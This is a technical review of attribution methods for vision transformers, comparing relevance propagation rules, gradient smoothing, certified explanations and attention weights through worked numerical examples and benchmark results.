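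The FullGrad paper applies Integrated Gradients to a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The attributions are 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Each pair sums to the function's output, yet the second pair makes the second input appear more important, even though the function is three times as sensitive to the first input at both points. FullGrad avoids this conflict between summing to the output and reflecting local sensitivity by scoring the biases separately, but those scores belong to no input.

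Completeness does not prevent noise in gradient maps. The noisy maps that led Smilkov and colleagues to invent SmoothGrad came from Inception v3, a convolutional network built from ReLU and batch normalisation, whose gradients add up to the correct total. This is another reason to be cautious about Mehri and colleagues' claim that completeness explains the success of gradient methods on convolutional networks.

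#### What disappears with the query-key path

When attention weights are held constant, an attribution map can show what each patch contributed given where the model attended, but not why the model attended there.

Suppose the class token attends equally to two patches and to nothing else. Before weighting, the value of the first patch, which shows the object, adds 1 to the target score, and the value of the second, which is blank, adds 0. The score is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.5$. If the attention weights are held constant, the object patch is attributed 0.5 and the blank patch 0, which correctly sum to the score. But removing the blank patch makes the softmax shift all the weight to the object patch and raises the score to 1, so the blank patch was lowering the score by 0.5 even though its attribution is 0.

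A patch can also influence the output through the query. In an early layer, it may change the class token so that the token attends to a different part of the image in later layers. The repaired gradient follows only the information that the class token then collects, so the patch gets no credit for redirecting attention. Treating LayerNorm's denominator as constant has a similar but milder effect, because the repaired gradient then leaves out how a large entry in a token shrinks all the others.

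Mehri and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off in general terms. They prefer scaling where possible because it preserves information from both routes, and they cut a route only when it isn't complete. The cut helped on EVA2-S, where restoring the ordinary softmax gradient lowered the deletion score from 71.7 to 65.2. This shows that the ordinary gradient is a poor measure of how patches influence attention, not that their influence is unimportant. Activation patching, which replaces a vector inside the model and lets the attention weights change in response, can detect that influence directly.

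## Relevance propagation through attention and normalisation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was already holding attention weights constant before LibraGrad. LRP passes the target score backwards through a trained network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn until every patch or pixel has a share, called its relevance. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. If conservation holds in every layer, the final map is complete.

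Researchers first developed LRP to score individual pixels in image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a transformer to score attention heads. In attention, the model multiplies values by weights and computes both from the tokens, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between them, which earlier networks did not require.

### One layer in numbers

For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the basic rule divides each output's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

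$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, an output with inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 6 and −2, so its value is 4. If the later layers assign this output a relevance of 8, the first input receives $\tfrac{6}{4} \cdot 8 = 12$ and the second receives $-\tfrac{2}{4} \cdot 8 = -4$, which sum to 8.

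Now add a bias of 1, so that the output is 5, and let its relevance be 10. The inputs again receive 12 and −4, and the bias receives the remaining 2. Conservation still holds if the bias counts as an extra input, but the scores on the image no longer add up to the total.

The constant $\varepsilon$ can also absorb relevance. Without it, if the contributions are 6 and −5.9, the output is 0.1 and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 60 and −59. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves both shares, so half of the total relevance is lost. Real implementations use much smaller values, which lose less relevance but leave such extreme shares in place.

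LRP passes relevance back unchanged through functions with one input and one output, such as GELU, because there is only one input to receive it. This has the same effect as LibraGrad's rule of holding GELU's gate constant.

### Two rules for attention

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated Input×Gradient as a form of LRP and checked which modules break conservation of relevance. They derived that LayerNorm nearly cancels the relevance, letting through only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \sigma^2)$. In attention, the error in the total relevance depends on the covariance between the query-key scores that enter the softmax and the tokens being averaged. This covariance is rarely zero because the model computes the scores from those same tokens.

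Their solution treats the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as the fixed weights of a linear layer and applies the basic rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

The method also treats LayerNorm's denominator as a constant. Implementing this only requires blocking the gradient at these two places and running Input×Gradient. All relevance then flows through the values, and the queries receive zero. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

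Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the treatment of LayerNorm but also send relevance through the attention weights. Each output of attention is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. AttnLRP divides the relevance among these products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between weight and value. A weight therefore receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

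and the values receive the other half. The argument for equal shares is that a product is zero as soon as either factor is zero, so neither factor contributes anything alone. Without the 2 in the denominator, the total would double, as it does with ordinary gradients.

The weights' relevance then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its first-order Taylor approximation at the current input. If $x_i$ is a match and $s_i$ the resulting weight, the rule is

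$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

The product rule divides each match's relevance once more, half to the query and half to the key.

The Taylor rule deliberately does not conserve relevance among the inputs. A softmax over $N$ matches returns $1/N$ everywhere when all matches are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that this constant acts like a bias and belongs to no input. Earlier methods enforced conservation by passing relevance through the softmax unchanged or by spreading the bias equally over the matches. Both rules can assign relevance to a match of exactly zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero. In one example on the language model LLaMA 2, relevance values reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$ under these two rules but stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

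### When a patch only steers attention

The two methods disagree most about a patch that affects the output only by changing where the model attends. In the earlier example, the class token attends equally to a blank patch and an object patch with a value of 1, so the score is 0.5. Suppose both matches start at 0. A third patch, in an earlier layer, then changes the class token's query so that its match with the object rises to 2. The object's weight and the score both rise to 0.88. The third patch has raised the score by 0.38 without contributing any value itself.

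CP-LRP assigns 0.88 to the object and 0 to the third patch. AttnLRP assigns 0.44 to the object's value and the other 0.44 to its attention weight. The softmax rule passes only $2 \cdot (0.44 - 0.88 \cdot 0.44) \approx 0.10$ of the attention weight's share to the match, and the softmax's hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.34. Half of what the match receives, about 0.05, reaches the query, so the third patch can receive about 0.05, although its effect is 0.38.

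Stronger steering increases the shortfall. If the match rises to 5, the third patch's effect grows to 0.49, but the query's relevance shrinks to 0.008, because the softmax is almost flat when one weight is close to 1. Achtibat and colleagues note that despite this saturation, relevance can still flow through the values inside attention. This protects the object patch's score but not the score of the patch that steered attention.

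The Taylor rule can also give relevance the wrong sign. Without the third patch, attention is equal again and the blank patch halves the score. If both matches are 2, the rule gives the blank patch's match −0.25, which at least has the right sign. If both are −2, it gives +0.25, although the attention weights and output are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between matches. Achtibat and colleagues suggest a variant for vision transformers that keeps only positive contributions at the softmax. With matches of 2, it would give the blank patch zero relevance.

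Ali and colleagues defend constant weights because the rule conserves relevance by design and a similar rule had already outperformed gradient methods on recurrent networks. Achtibat and colleagues object that it cuts off the queries and keys, which makes explanations less faithful and leaves the neurons in those layers without scores. They are right that CP-LRP cannot detect steering. AttnLRP can, but these examples show that the amount of relevance it assigns is a poor measure of the effect. The equal split is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how the software groups a product. Three factors multiplied together would get a third each, but if the software multiplies two of them first, those two get a quarter each and the last gets a half.

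So neither score shows how much a patch mattered by redirecting attention. The CP-LRP score is easier to interpret because it leaves out that influence entirely.

### The original experiments on images

Ali and colleagues tested their method mostly on text. Their only image experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, cut into small irregular regions and classified by a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. They added regions in order of relevance, plotted the probability of the correct class, and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better. A random order scored 0.324, Input×Gradient 0.942 and the full method 0.948. The attention rule alone gave no improvement, while the LayerNorm rule alone reached 0.947. The full method was therefore only slightly better than Input×Gradient on images, although it improved the score from 0.847 to 0.908 on a set of film reviews.

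The conservation check was more informative. On MNIST, the summed Input×Gradient scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's outputs. The new method's sums followed the outputs closely, with small deviations that Ali and colleagues attributed to biases.

Achtibat and colleagues used real vision transformers and 3,200 ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero in both orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the class's logit. Higher is better:

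| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

In linear layers outside attention, the γ-rule multiplies contributions that have the same sign as the output by $1 + \gamma$ before computing each input's share of the relevance. This makes the scores less extreme when inputs have opposing effects. In the example with contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 8, a γ of 0.25 changes the shares from 12 and −4 to about 10.9 and −2.9.

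On ViT-B-16, using the γ-rule in linear layers raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, and propagating relevance through the softmax added another 0.13. The treatment of linear layers therefore mattered far more than the treatment of the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from the softmax is small and recommend bypassing it on standard vision transformers when speed matters. They chose the rules for each layer type with the same kind of perturbation test used for these scores, which may favour both γ-rule methods, although they also tuned several of the competing methods.

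Results differed for language models. Replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's on LLaMA 2 raised the score for predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles from 7.85 to 9.49. The softmax route seems to carry more useful information in language models than in image classification, or at least AttnLRP captures more of it.

### Later tests and the missing totals

Mehri and colleagues later compared both methods on seven vision transformers. They measured completeness error, the gap between the predicted class's logit and the sum of the attributions, on 100 ImageNet images. The table sets these errors beside the results of their deletion test, in which higher scores are better:

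| Model | Error, CP-LRP | Error, AttnLRP | Deletion, CP-LRP | Deletion, AttnLRP | Deletion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 11.0 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 29.5 |
| EVA2-S | 1,233.1 | 2.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 | 21.2 |
| BEiT2-L | 139.4 | 38.2 | 26.2 | 37.7 | 18.3 |
| FlexiViT-L | 7.8 | 4.3 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| SigLIP-L | 69.0 | 30.4 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 32.8 |
| CLIP-H | 15.4 | 2.9 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 28.0 |
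| DeiT3-H | 18.1 | 5.9 | 56.3 | 40.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 216.1 | 13.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 25.4 |

CP-LRP is designed to conserve relevance, but its average error is 216.1 logits, most of which comes from one model, EVA2-S. Without EVA2-S, the average is 46.5, which is still large. Several leaks of relevance could contribute to it.

Biases are one source of conservation error, the difference between the model's output and the total relevance assigned to its inputs. Every linear layer has biases, and any relevance they absorb is missing from the input total. Their share can be large and negative, in which case the input total exceeds the output.

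The MLP is another source of error. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues', applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the MLP's activation function. With an ordinary gradient, GELU can reverse the sign of an attribution. At an input of −1 it returns −0.16, but the input times the gradient is +0.08. EVA2-S also uses self-gating, where an ordinary gradient doubles the total, which may explain why its error is so extreme. Missing biases are another possible cause, because a version of DecompX without biases missed the total by 911.2 on the same model.

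AttnLRP has rules for these operations, but its softmax rule absorbs some relevance by design. In the steering example, it absorbed 0.34 of a score of 0.88. A correct implementation can therefore still have a completeness error, so the error of 13.6 is weak evidence against the method.

The measure also wrongly favours maps whose scores sum to nearly zero. A map of all zeros would have an error equal to the size of the logit. LayerNorm pushes the total for plain Input×Gradient towards zero, and the method's average error is only 8.3, lower than that of either LRP method, yet it does worse than both in deletion tests.

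As with DecompX, the error is a poor predictor of how well a method ranks patches. AttnLRP has the smaller error on all seven models but the better deletion score on only five. On FlexiViT-L its error is 4.3, but its deletion score is barely above random. On DeiT3-H its deletion score is almost 16 points below CP-LRP's.

LibraGrad's Input×Gradient is a more direct comparison for the dispute over attention. Like CP-LRP, it relies on the values alone, but it has rules for the MLP. It averages 45.1 in deletion, about the same as AttnLRP's 44.9 and higher than CP-LRP's 39.8, although CP-LRP beats it on SigLIP-L and DeiT3-H. Much of AttnLRP's average advantage over CP-LRP may therefore come from operations outside attention.

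The two sets of experiments give conflicting results for AttnLRP. In Achtibat and colleagues' test on ViT-B-16, it scored more than twice as high as gradient-weighted attention rollout. Mehri and colleagues tested the same rollout method under the name GenAtt, and on their ViT-B it scored 58.2 to AttnLRP's 38.5. One difference is that Achtibat and colleagues removed individual pixels, which puts a method with one score per patch at a disadvantage, whereas Mehri and colleagues removed whole patches. The choice of γ could also matter, since Achtibat and colleagues warn that it needs tuning for each model.

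### Automatic rules and the relevance of position

LRP needs a rule for every new module, so in practice an implementation can overlook an operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the basic operations that automatic differentiation software records while a model runs. Its method, DynamicLRP, goes backwards through this record and normally waits at each operation until all the relevance from later operations has arrived. When an operation has to postpone its division, the algorithm stores the pending step and resolves it later. Attaching rules to basic operations could prevent an implementation from overlooking a module, but it doesn't settle which rule the softmax should have.

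Position vectors cause a loss of relevance that better software alone would not fix. Each patch token includes a position vector, so part of the relevance that reaches the token belongs to the position. *Revisiting LRP* proves that leaving this part out violates conservation and proposes using the basic rule to split the token's relevance between patch and position. If one entry of a token is 4, with 3 from the patch and 1 from the position vector, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. The method, PA-LRP, adds both parts to the patch's score.

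Some newer transformers instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. The rotation affects only the query-key scores, so relevance can be assigned to positions only by propagating it through the softmax. PA-LRP therefore builds on AttnLRP for these models, because CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants and would always give rotary positions a score of zero.

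PA-LRP conserves total relevance when dividing it, but the final map does not preserve that total because the last step discards all negative values before summing the rest. The paper also presents maps that are less fragmented and cover more of the object, which is evidence only of plausibility. Its deletion results are hard to interpret because removing a token removes both its content and its position. A high score could mean that the model relied on what the patch shows or on where it sits, and a single heatmap does not distinguish between the two.

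## Noise, grid patterns and the stability of pixel-level maps

Pixel-level attribution maps for vision transformers are often grainy, and the patch borders show up in them as a grid. DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues proposed in February 2026, removes much of the grain and the grid by averaging over many altered copies of the image. The averaged maps are steadier and usually put more of their attribution on the object, but averaging can erase features the model responds to.

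### Where the grid comes from

In a ViT-B/16, the gradient reaches the pixels through the linear map $E$, also called the patch embedding. If $g_i$ is the gradient at the token of patch $i$, the gradient at its pixels is

$$\nabla_{x^i} f = g_i E^\top$$

All 196 patches share the same $E$, so each square of the map is a mixture of the same 768 learned patterns. Nothing in this step keeps the map's values similar across the border between two patches. In a convolutional network the filters usually overlap, which links the values of neighbouring pixels.

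*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared gradient-based maps from two convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16 trained under the same protocol. The transformer's maps consistently showed the patches, and the paper concludes that patch size limits the map's resolution. That conclusion is too strong for ViT-B/16, because the patch embedding $E$ maps the 768 pixel values in each patch to 768 numbers. Unless $E$ loses information, the gradient can form any pattern inside a patch.

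Some of the grid pattern is already present in the forward pass, so it isn't purely a side effect of computing gradients. *ElasticDino* (2026) describes position-dependent patterns in the feature maps of vision transformers, most prominent in areas where the image has nearly constant colour but the feature values still vary. In those areas the feature channels tended to change in the same direction. The mean squared cosine between their gradients was about 0.73, compared with 0.5 for random directions.

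Blocks in a Grad-CAM map have a different origin. Nishankar and colleagues found them on Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. These transformers end in a 7 by 7 feature map, which the software enlarges 32 times, and the block edges line up with the cells of that map. Gradient maps on Swin had no such blocks but, judged by eye, showed a finer texture aligned with the local windows in which Swin computes attention.

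The cause of the grain is better understood in convolutional networks. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced it to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and operations that skip positions. Replacing max-pooling with averaging weakened a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. Filtering the finest detail out of the plain gradient raised its insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28 on a ResNet50, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 on a ViT. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers having no pooling or skipping, and do not identify the cause of the remaining noise. However, the patch embedding does skip positions, since it is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time.

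### Splitting the gradient in two

DAVE starts from the fact that many layers of a transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. Wróbel and colleagues write such a layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $B$ is a constant bias. In attention, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights, in GELU the gate, and in LayerNorm the division by the standard deviation. The product rule then splits the layer's derivative into two terms:

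$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The effective transformation is what the layer does to this particular input. Operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly.

For a single variable $x$ and a gate $g$, the layer computes $f(x) = g(x)\,x$, and its derivative is $g(x) + x\,g'(x)$. For GELU at $x = 1$, the gate $g(x)$ is 0.84 and the term $x\,g'(x)$, which comes from the gate changing with $x$, is 0.24. They add up to the gradient of 1.08 from the earlier example.

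When a gate has a fine ripple, the operator variation term can be much larger than the rest of the gradient. With $g(x) = 0.5 + 0.01\sin(300x)$, for example, the gate stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the layer roughly halves its input. But near $x = 1$ the variation term swings between −3 and 3, and the gradient between −2.5 and 3.5. A change in $x$ of about 0.01 can take the gradient from one extreme to the other. A map built from this gradient would look like noise, even though the layer does almost the same thing throughout.

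DAVE turns this decomposition into a map in four steps:

1. It keeps only the effective transformation of every layer by blocking the gradient through the weights, gates and denominators.
2. It repeats the calculation on altered versions of the image. It mirrors the image half the time, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to 10% of its width and height, then moves each result back into the original position before averaging.
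3. It adds Gaussian noise to each version, so the same average also smooths over small differences in pixel values.
4. It multiplies the averaged transformation by the original image, entry by entry.

In one formula, with $\tau$ for the random movement, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $W_L$ for the effective transformation of the whole network:

$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W_L(\tau(X+\epsilon))\big)\big] \odot X$$

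Wróbel and colleagues used 50 samples, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass, and found that using more did not improve their scores.

Averaging maps from shifted copies of an image can weaken the grid pattern because the grid stays fixed to the frame while the object moves. When the maps are shifted back, the object lines up but the patch borders don't. On a 224-pixel image, the shifts reach 22 pixels either way, more than a full patch width, so the borders land at every possible offset. The proof for this step shows that averaging preserves whatever moves exactly with the image and does not enlarge the rest, but not that the grid disappears. It also assumes very small movements, so it does not cover mirror images.

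For ViT-B/16, DAVE's first step follows the same rules as LibraGrad, so DAVE also misses patches that only redirect attention. Wróbel and colleagues argue that averaging over neighbouring images recovers the stable part of the discarded variation. The average does reflect differences in attention weights between altered images. But DAVE blocks the gradient through those weights in every sample, so a patch that acts only by redirecting attention gets zero attribution in each sample and in the average.

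### Localisation and deletion

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on ViT-B, DeiT-B, DeiT-III-B and DINO-B, which are all the same size. DeiT-B and DeiT-III-B differ from ViT-B mainly in how they were trained, and DINO-B learned its features without labels. The grid test joins four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 square and measures the share of positive attribution for one class that falls on that class's image. A uniform map would score 25%. Their energy test uses a rectangle around the object rather than its exact outline.

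Each cell gives the grid score and then the energy score, in per cent:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
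| Transformer Attribution | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* introduces Transformer Attribution. LeGrad sums gradients with respect to attention maps across layers. Both methods score whole patches.

DAVE scores highest in the grid test on all four models, by almost 12 points on DeiT-III-B but by less than 2 on ViT-B and DINO-B. In the energy test, it leads by half a point on DeiT-III-B but comes third on ViT-B, with 78.60 against 80.82 for Transformer Attribution and 80.06 for LeGrad. Pixel detail therefore adds little to the energy score, which is unsurprising because the test only measures whether attribution falls inside a rectangle. The comparison leaves out LibraGrad. It also scores only the finished method, so it is unclear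 how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from dropping operator variation.

Results on B-cos networks, which are designed to provide their own explanations, support the idea that the patch embedding causes part of the problem. One version cuts the image into patches directly, while another first passes it through a few convolutions. The built-in explanation scored 79.67% in the grid test without the convolutions and 87.66% with them. DAVE scored 4.33 points higher than the built-in explanation without the convolutions but only 0.77 points higher with them, as expected if the convolutions had already removed much of what DAVE averages away.

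The deletion test removes the least important pixels first and tracks the probability of the target class. DAVE's curves were the flattest on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B, so the pixels it ranks lowest seem to matter little. Wróbel and colleagues did not test the top of the ranking by removing the most important pixels first.

Smooth maps may also have an advantage in such a test regardless of what they show. With a noisy map, the deleted pixels are scattered all over the image, while a smooth map leaves whole regions intact. Muzellec and colleagues ran a control experiment with random maps, which contained no information about the model. The average probability during deletion was 0.205 when the map was one smooth blob and 0.138 when the same values were scattered. The comparison is indirect because they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first.

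### The model or a smoothed version of it

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which gives the exact gradient of a different function, $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)]$, the average output on noisy images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*) call such a function a surrogate and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between its gradient and the gradient of $f$, summed over the data.

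Averaging over noisy inputs can distort a correct attribution when a gate is steep. Suppose the gate is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 above it. At $x = 1.1$ the output is 1.1, and the effective transformation correctly attributes 1.1 to the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the gate is open in only 58% of the samples, so the averaged attribution is 0.64. The original attribution had no noise to remove, and the averaged one corresponds to a softer gate than the one in the model.

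DAVE uses large amounts of noise on standard transformers. For each sample, it draws a number $t$ between 0 and 0.5, scales the image by $1-t$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}$. At $t = 0.5$, the image has half its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, which exceeds the scaled image's 0.5 if the original pixel values had a standard deviation of one. Wróbel and colleagues found that ViT-B's predictions changed more under noise than DeiT-III-B's. Especially for ViT-B, part of the average may therefore come from noisy images that the model classifies differently from the original.

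Researchers disagree about whether the fine detail means anything. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, and the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient maps fell from 0.390 to 0.202 (in units of one ten-thousandth). When fully trained, the smoother networks were also less accurate. At least some of the fine detail therefore reflects what a network has learned, and some of that is useful. Muzellec and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because a gradient without its finest detail predicted the effect of small image changes almost as well as the full gradient, including on a ViT. Their result depends on the choice of image changes, since a smooth change cannot reveal a dependence on fine texture.

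The theory of Mehrpanah and colleagues does not fully hold for transformers. It predicts rougher maps for ReLU than for smoother functions, but a ViT with GELU scored slightly higher for roughness (0.248) than one with ReLU (0.239). SmoothGrad lowered the frequency of the maps from 0.263 to 0.247 on a ResNet50 but barely changed it on a pretrained ViT-B/16, from 0.222 to 0.221.

They use this change in frequency as a proxy for the explanation gap. SmoothGrad is almost perfectly faithful on the ViT by this measure, but the measure can't support that conclusion. It ignores where in the image the detail lies, so two maps that highlight opposite corners can have the same frequency. It also gives the plain gradient a gap of zero by definition, even though the plain gradient often describes poorly what a transformer's inputs contribute.

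Wróbel and colleagues concede that grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but consider them uninformative about individual predictions because they vary little from image to image. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what distinguishes one image from others, but less suitable for someone who wants to know what the output depends on. Suppose a pixel contributes 0.3 to the score only because it lies on a patch border, and would contribute nothing at the other 15 horizontal offsets. Averaging over all 16 offsets gives it about 0.02, which is correct for the average position but wrong for the image the model received. Changing the pixels under the grid lines and measuring the output would show how much they matter.

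### Stability without faithfulness

A map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model. A faithful map has to change if a small change to the image makes the model rely on something else.

Wróbel and colleagues illustrate DAVE's stability with an image rotated by 5 degrees and shifted 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE kept highlighting the same features, while AttnLRP and LeGrad did not. But DAVE averages over rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 22 pixels, so it is stable under these changes largely by construction.

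Moderate smoothing can make maps both more stable and more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of smoothing. The maps became steadily more stable, changing less when the input changed. Their infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict changes in the output, fell at first and then rose, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful.

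#### Diffusion smoothing

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes stability in its definition of a "faithful" transformer. For every image within a given distance of the original, the $k$ patches with the most attention and the predicted probabilities must both stay largely the same. Neither condition compares the attention on a patch with its influence on the output, so a transformer whose attention was the same for every image would fully satisfy the first condition.

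Denoised diffusion smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before passing it to the transformer. The cleaning reduces the harm that noise would do to the transformer's predictions, and repeating the process with fresh noise makes the result more stable. The map then describes the denoiser and transformer combined, which is a different model from the original.

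Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the original study's ImageNet experiments. They made small, deliberately harmful changes to the images' pixels, then compared the maps with the object's outline. Smoothing raised the pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution from 0.73 to 0.77, close to the original study's rise from 0.73 to 0.76. Other baselines scored lower than in the original. Grad-CAM's average precision, for example, was 0.72 instead of 0.86. Kurek and colleagues worked from an outdated demonstration because they could not obtain the current code.

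They also tested the claim that smoothing can be added to any attribution method. These are the pixel accuracies under attack:

| Method | ViT, without | ViT, with | DeiT, without | DeiT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

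The claim holds only in part. Smoothing helped most methods on ViT, but on DeiT it made raw attention clearly worse and did not help LRP.

Kurek and colleagues also found problems in the mathematics. They found a counterexample to a theorem about when the predicted class stays the same, and fixed the theorem by changing a condition from "less than or equal to" to "less than". They replaced the proof of a second theorem, which they found insufficient, and could not confirm that the algorithm for calculating how large a change the model tolerates is correct. They would call the resulting transformer "robust" instead of "faithful" because "robust" fits the definition better. They also dispute that the method is efficient, since it increased running time more than tenfold in some cases.

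Making attributions more stable can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) obtains a stability guarantee by smoothing the classifier over images with randomly dropped features. A stronger guarantee requires dropping more features, which leaves the classifier with less information.

#### What a certificate guarantees

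In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) smooth the attribution map and leave the classifier unchanged. They compute maps for 100 noisy copies of an image and mark each pixel in each map as inside or outside the top $K$ per cent. If a pixel has the same mark in significantly more than 75 per cent of the copies, the method certifies it as important or unimportant. Otherwise the method abstains and colours the pixel grey.

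The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the pixel's mark in the smoothed map will not change under any alteration of the image smaller than a radius $R$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ and a threshold $\tau = 0.75$,

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \cdot 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

This radius limits the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The attack in the reproduction study could change each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by up to 8/255, for a total of about 12 by this measure. If both studies use pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack could be more than a hundred times larger than any change the certificate covers.

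The guarantee also does not establish whether the pixel matters to the model. On ResNet-18, gradients at the last layer produced nearly constant grid patterns that were among the most certifiable maps. In the grid test, these maps located the right image no better than chance. Removing the pixels they marked still caused a steep drop in confidence, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the way deleting a grid of pixels damages an image. A map can therefore be certifiably stable and do well in a deletion test without identifying the relevant region.

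On ViT-B/16, few pixels in the gradient maps could be certified. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the best balance between certified pixels and localisation.

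## Attention weights as evidence of importance

The class token's attention weights already have the form of an attribution map, and the forward pass computes them anyway. The argument for trusting them is that the classifier takes only the class token as input, and patches can affect that token only through attention, so the patches the token attended to most must have mattered most.

The two premises are true of a ViT-B/16, but the conclusion also depends on three assumptions, none of which holds in general: that a larger weight means a larger contribution, that the contribution favours the chosen class, and that the weights of one layer can represent those of all twelve.

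### What a weight leaves out

Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a patch's contribution depends on both. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a patch whose value vector has length 20. The second patch has a ninth of the weight, but it adds a vector of length 2, which is about 22 times as long as the vector of length 0.09 that the first patch adds.

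A patch's effect on a class score also depends on the direction of its value vector. Suppose the "cat" score is the first coordinate of the attention-weighted sum, the "dog" score is the second, and the two patches have value vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 20). With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first patch adds 0.09 to "cat" only, and the second adds 2 to "dog" only. The attention map therefore ranks the patches correctly for "cat" but not for "dog". It can't be correct for both, because the attention weights don't depend on the class.

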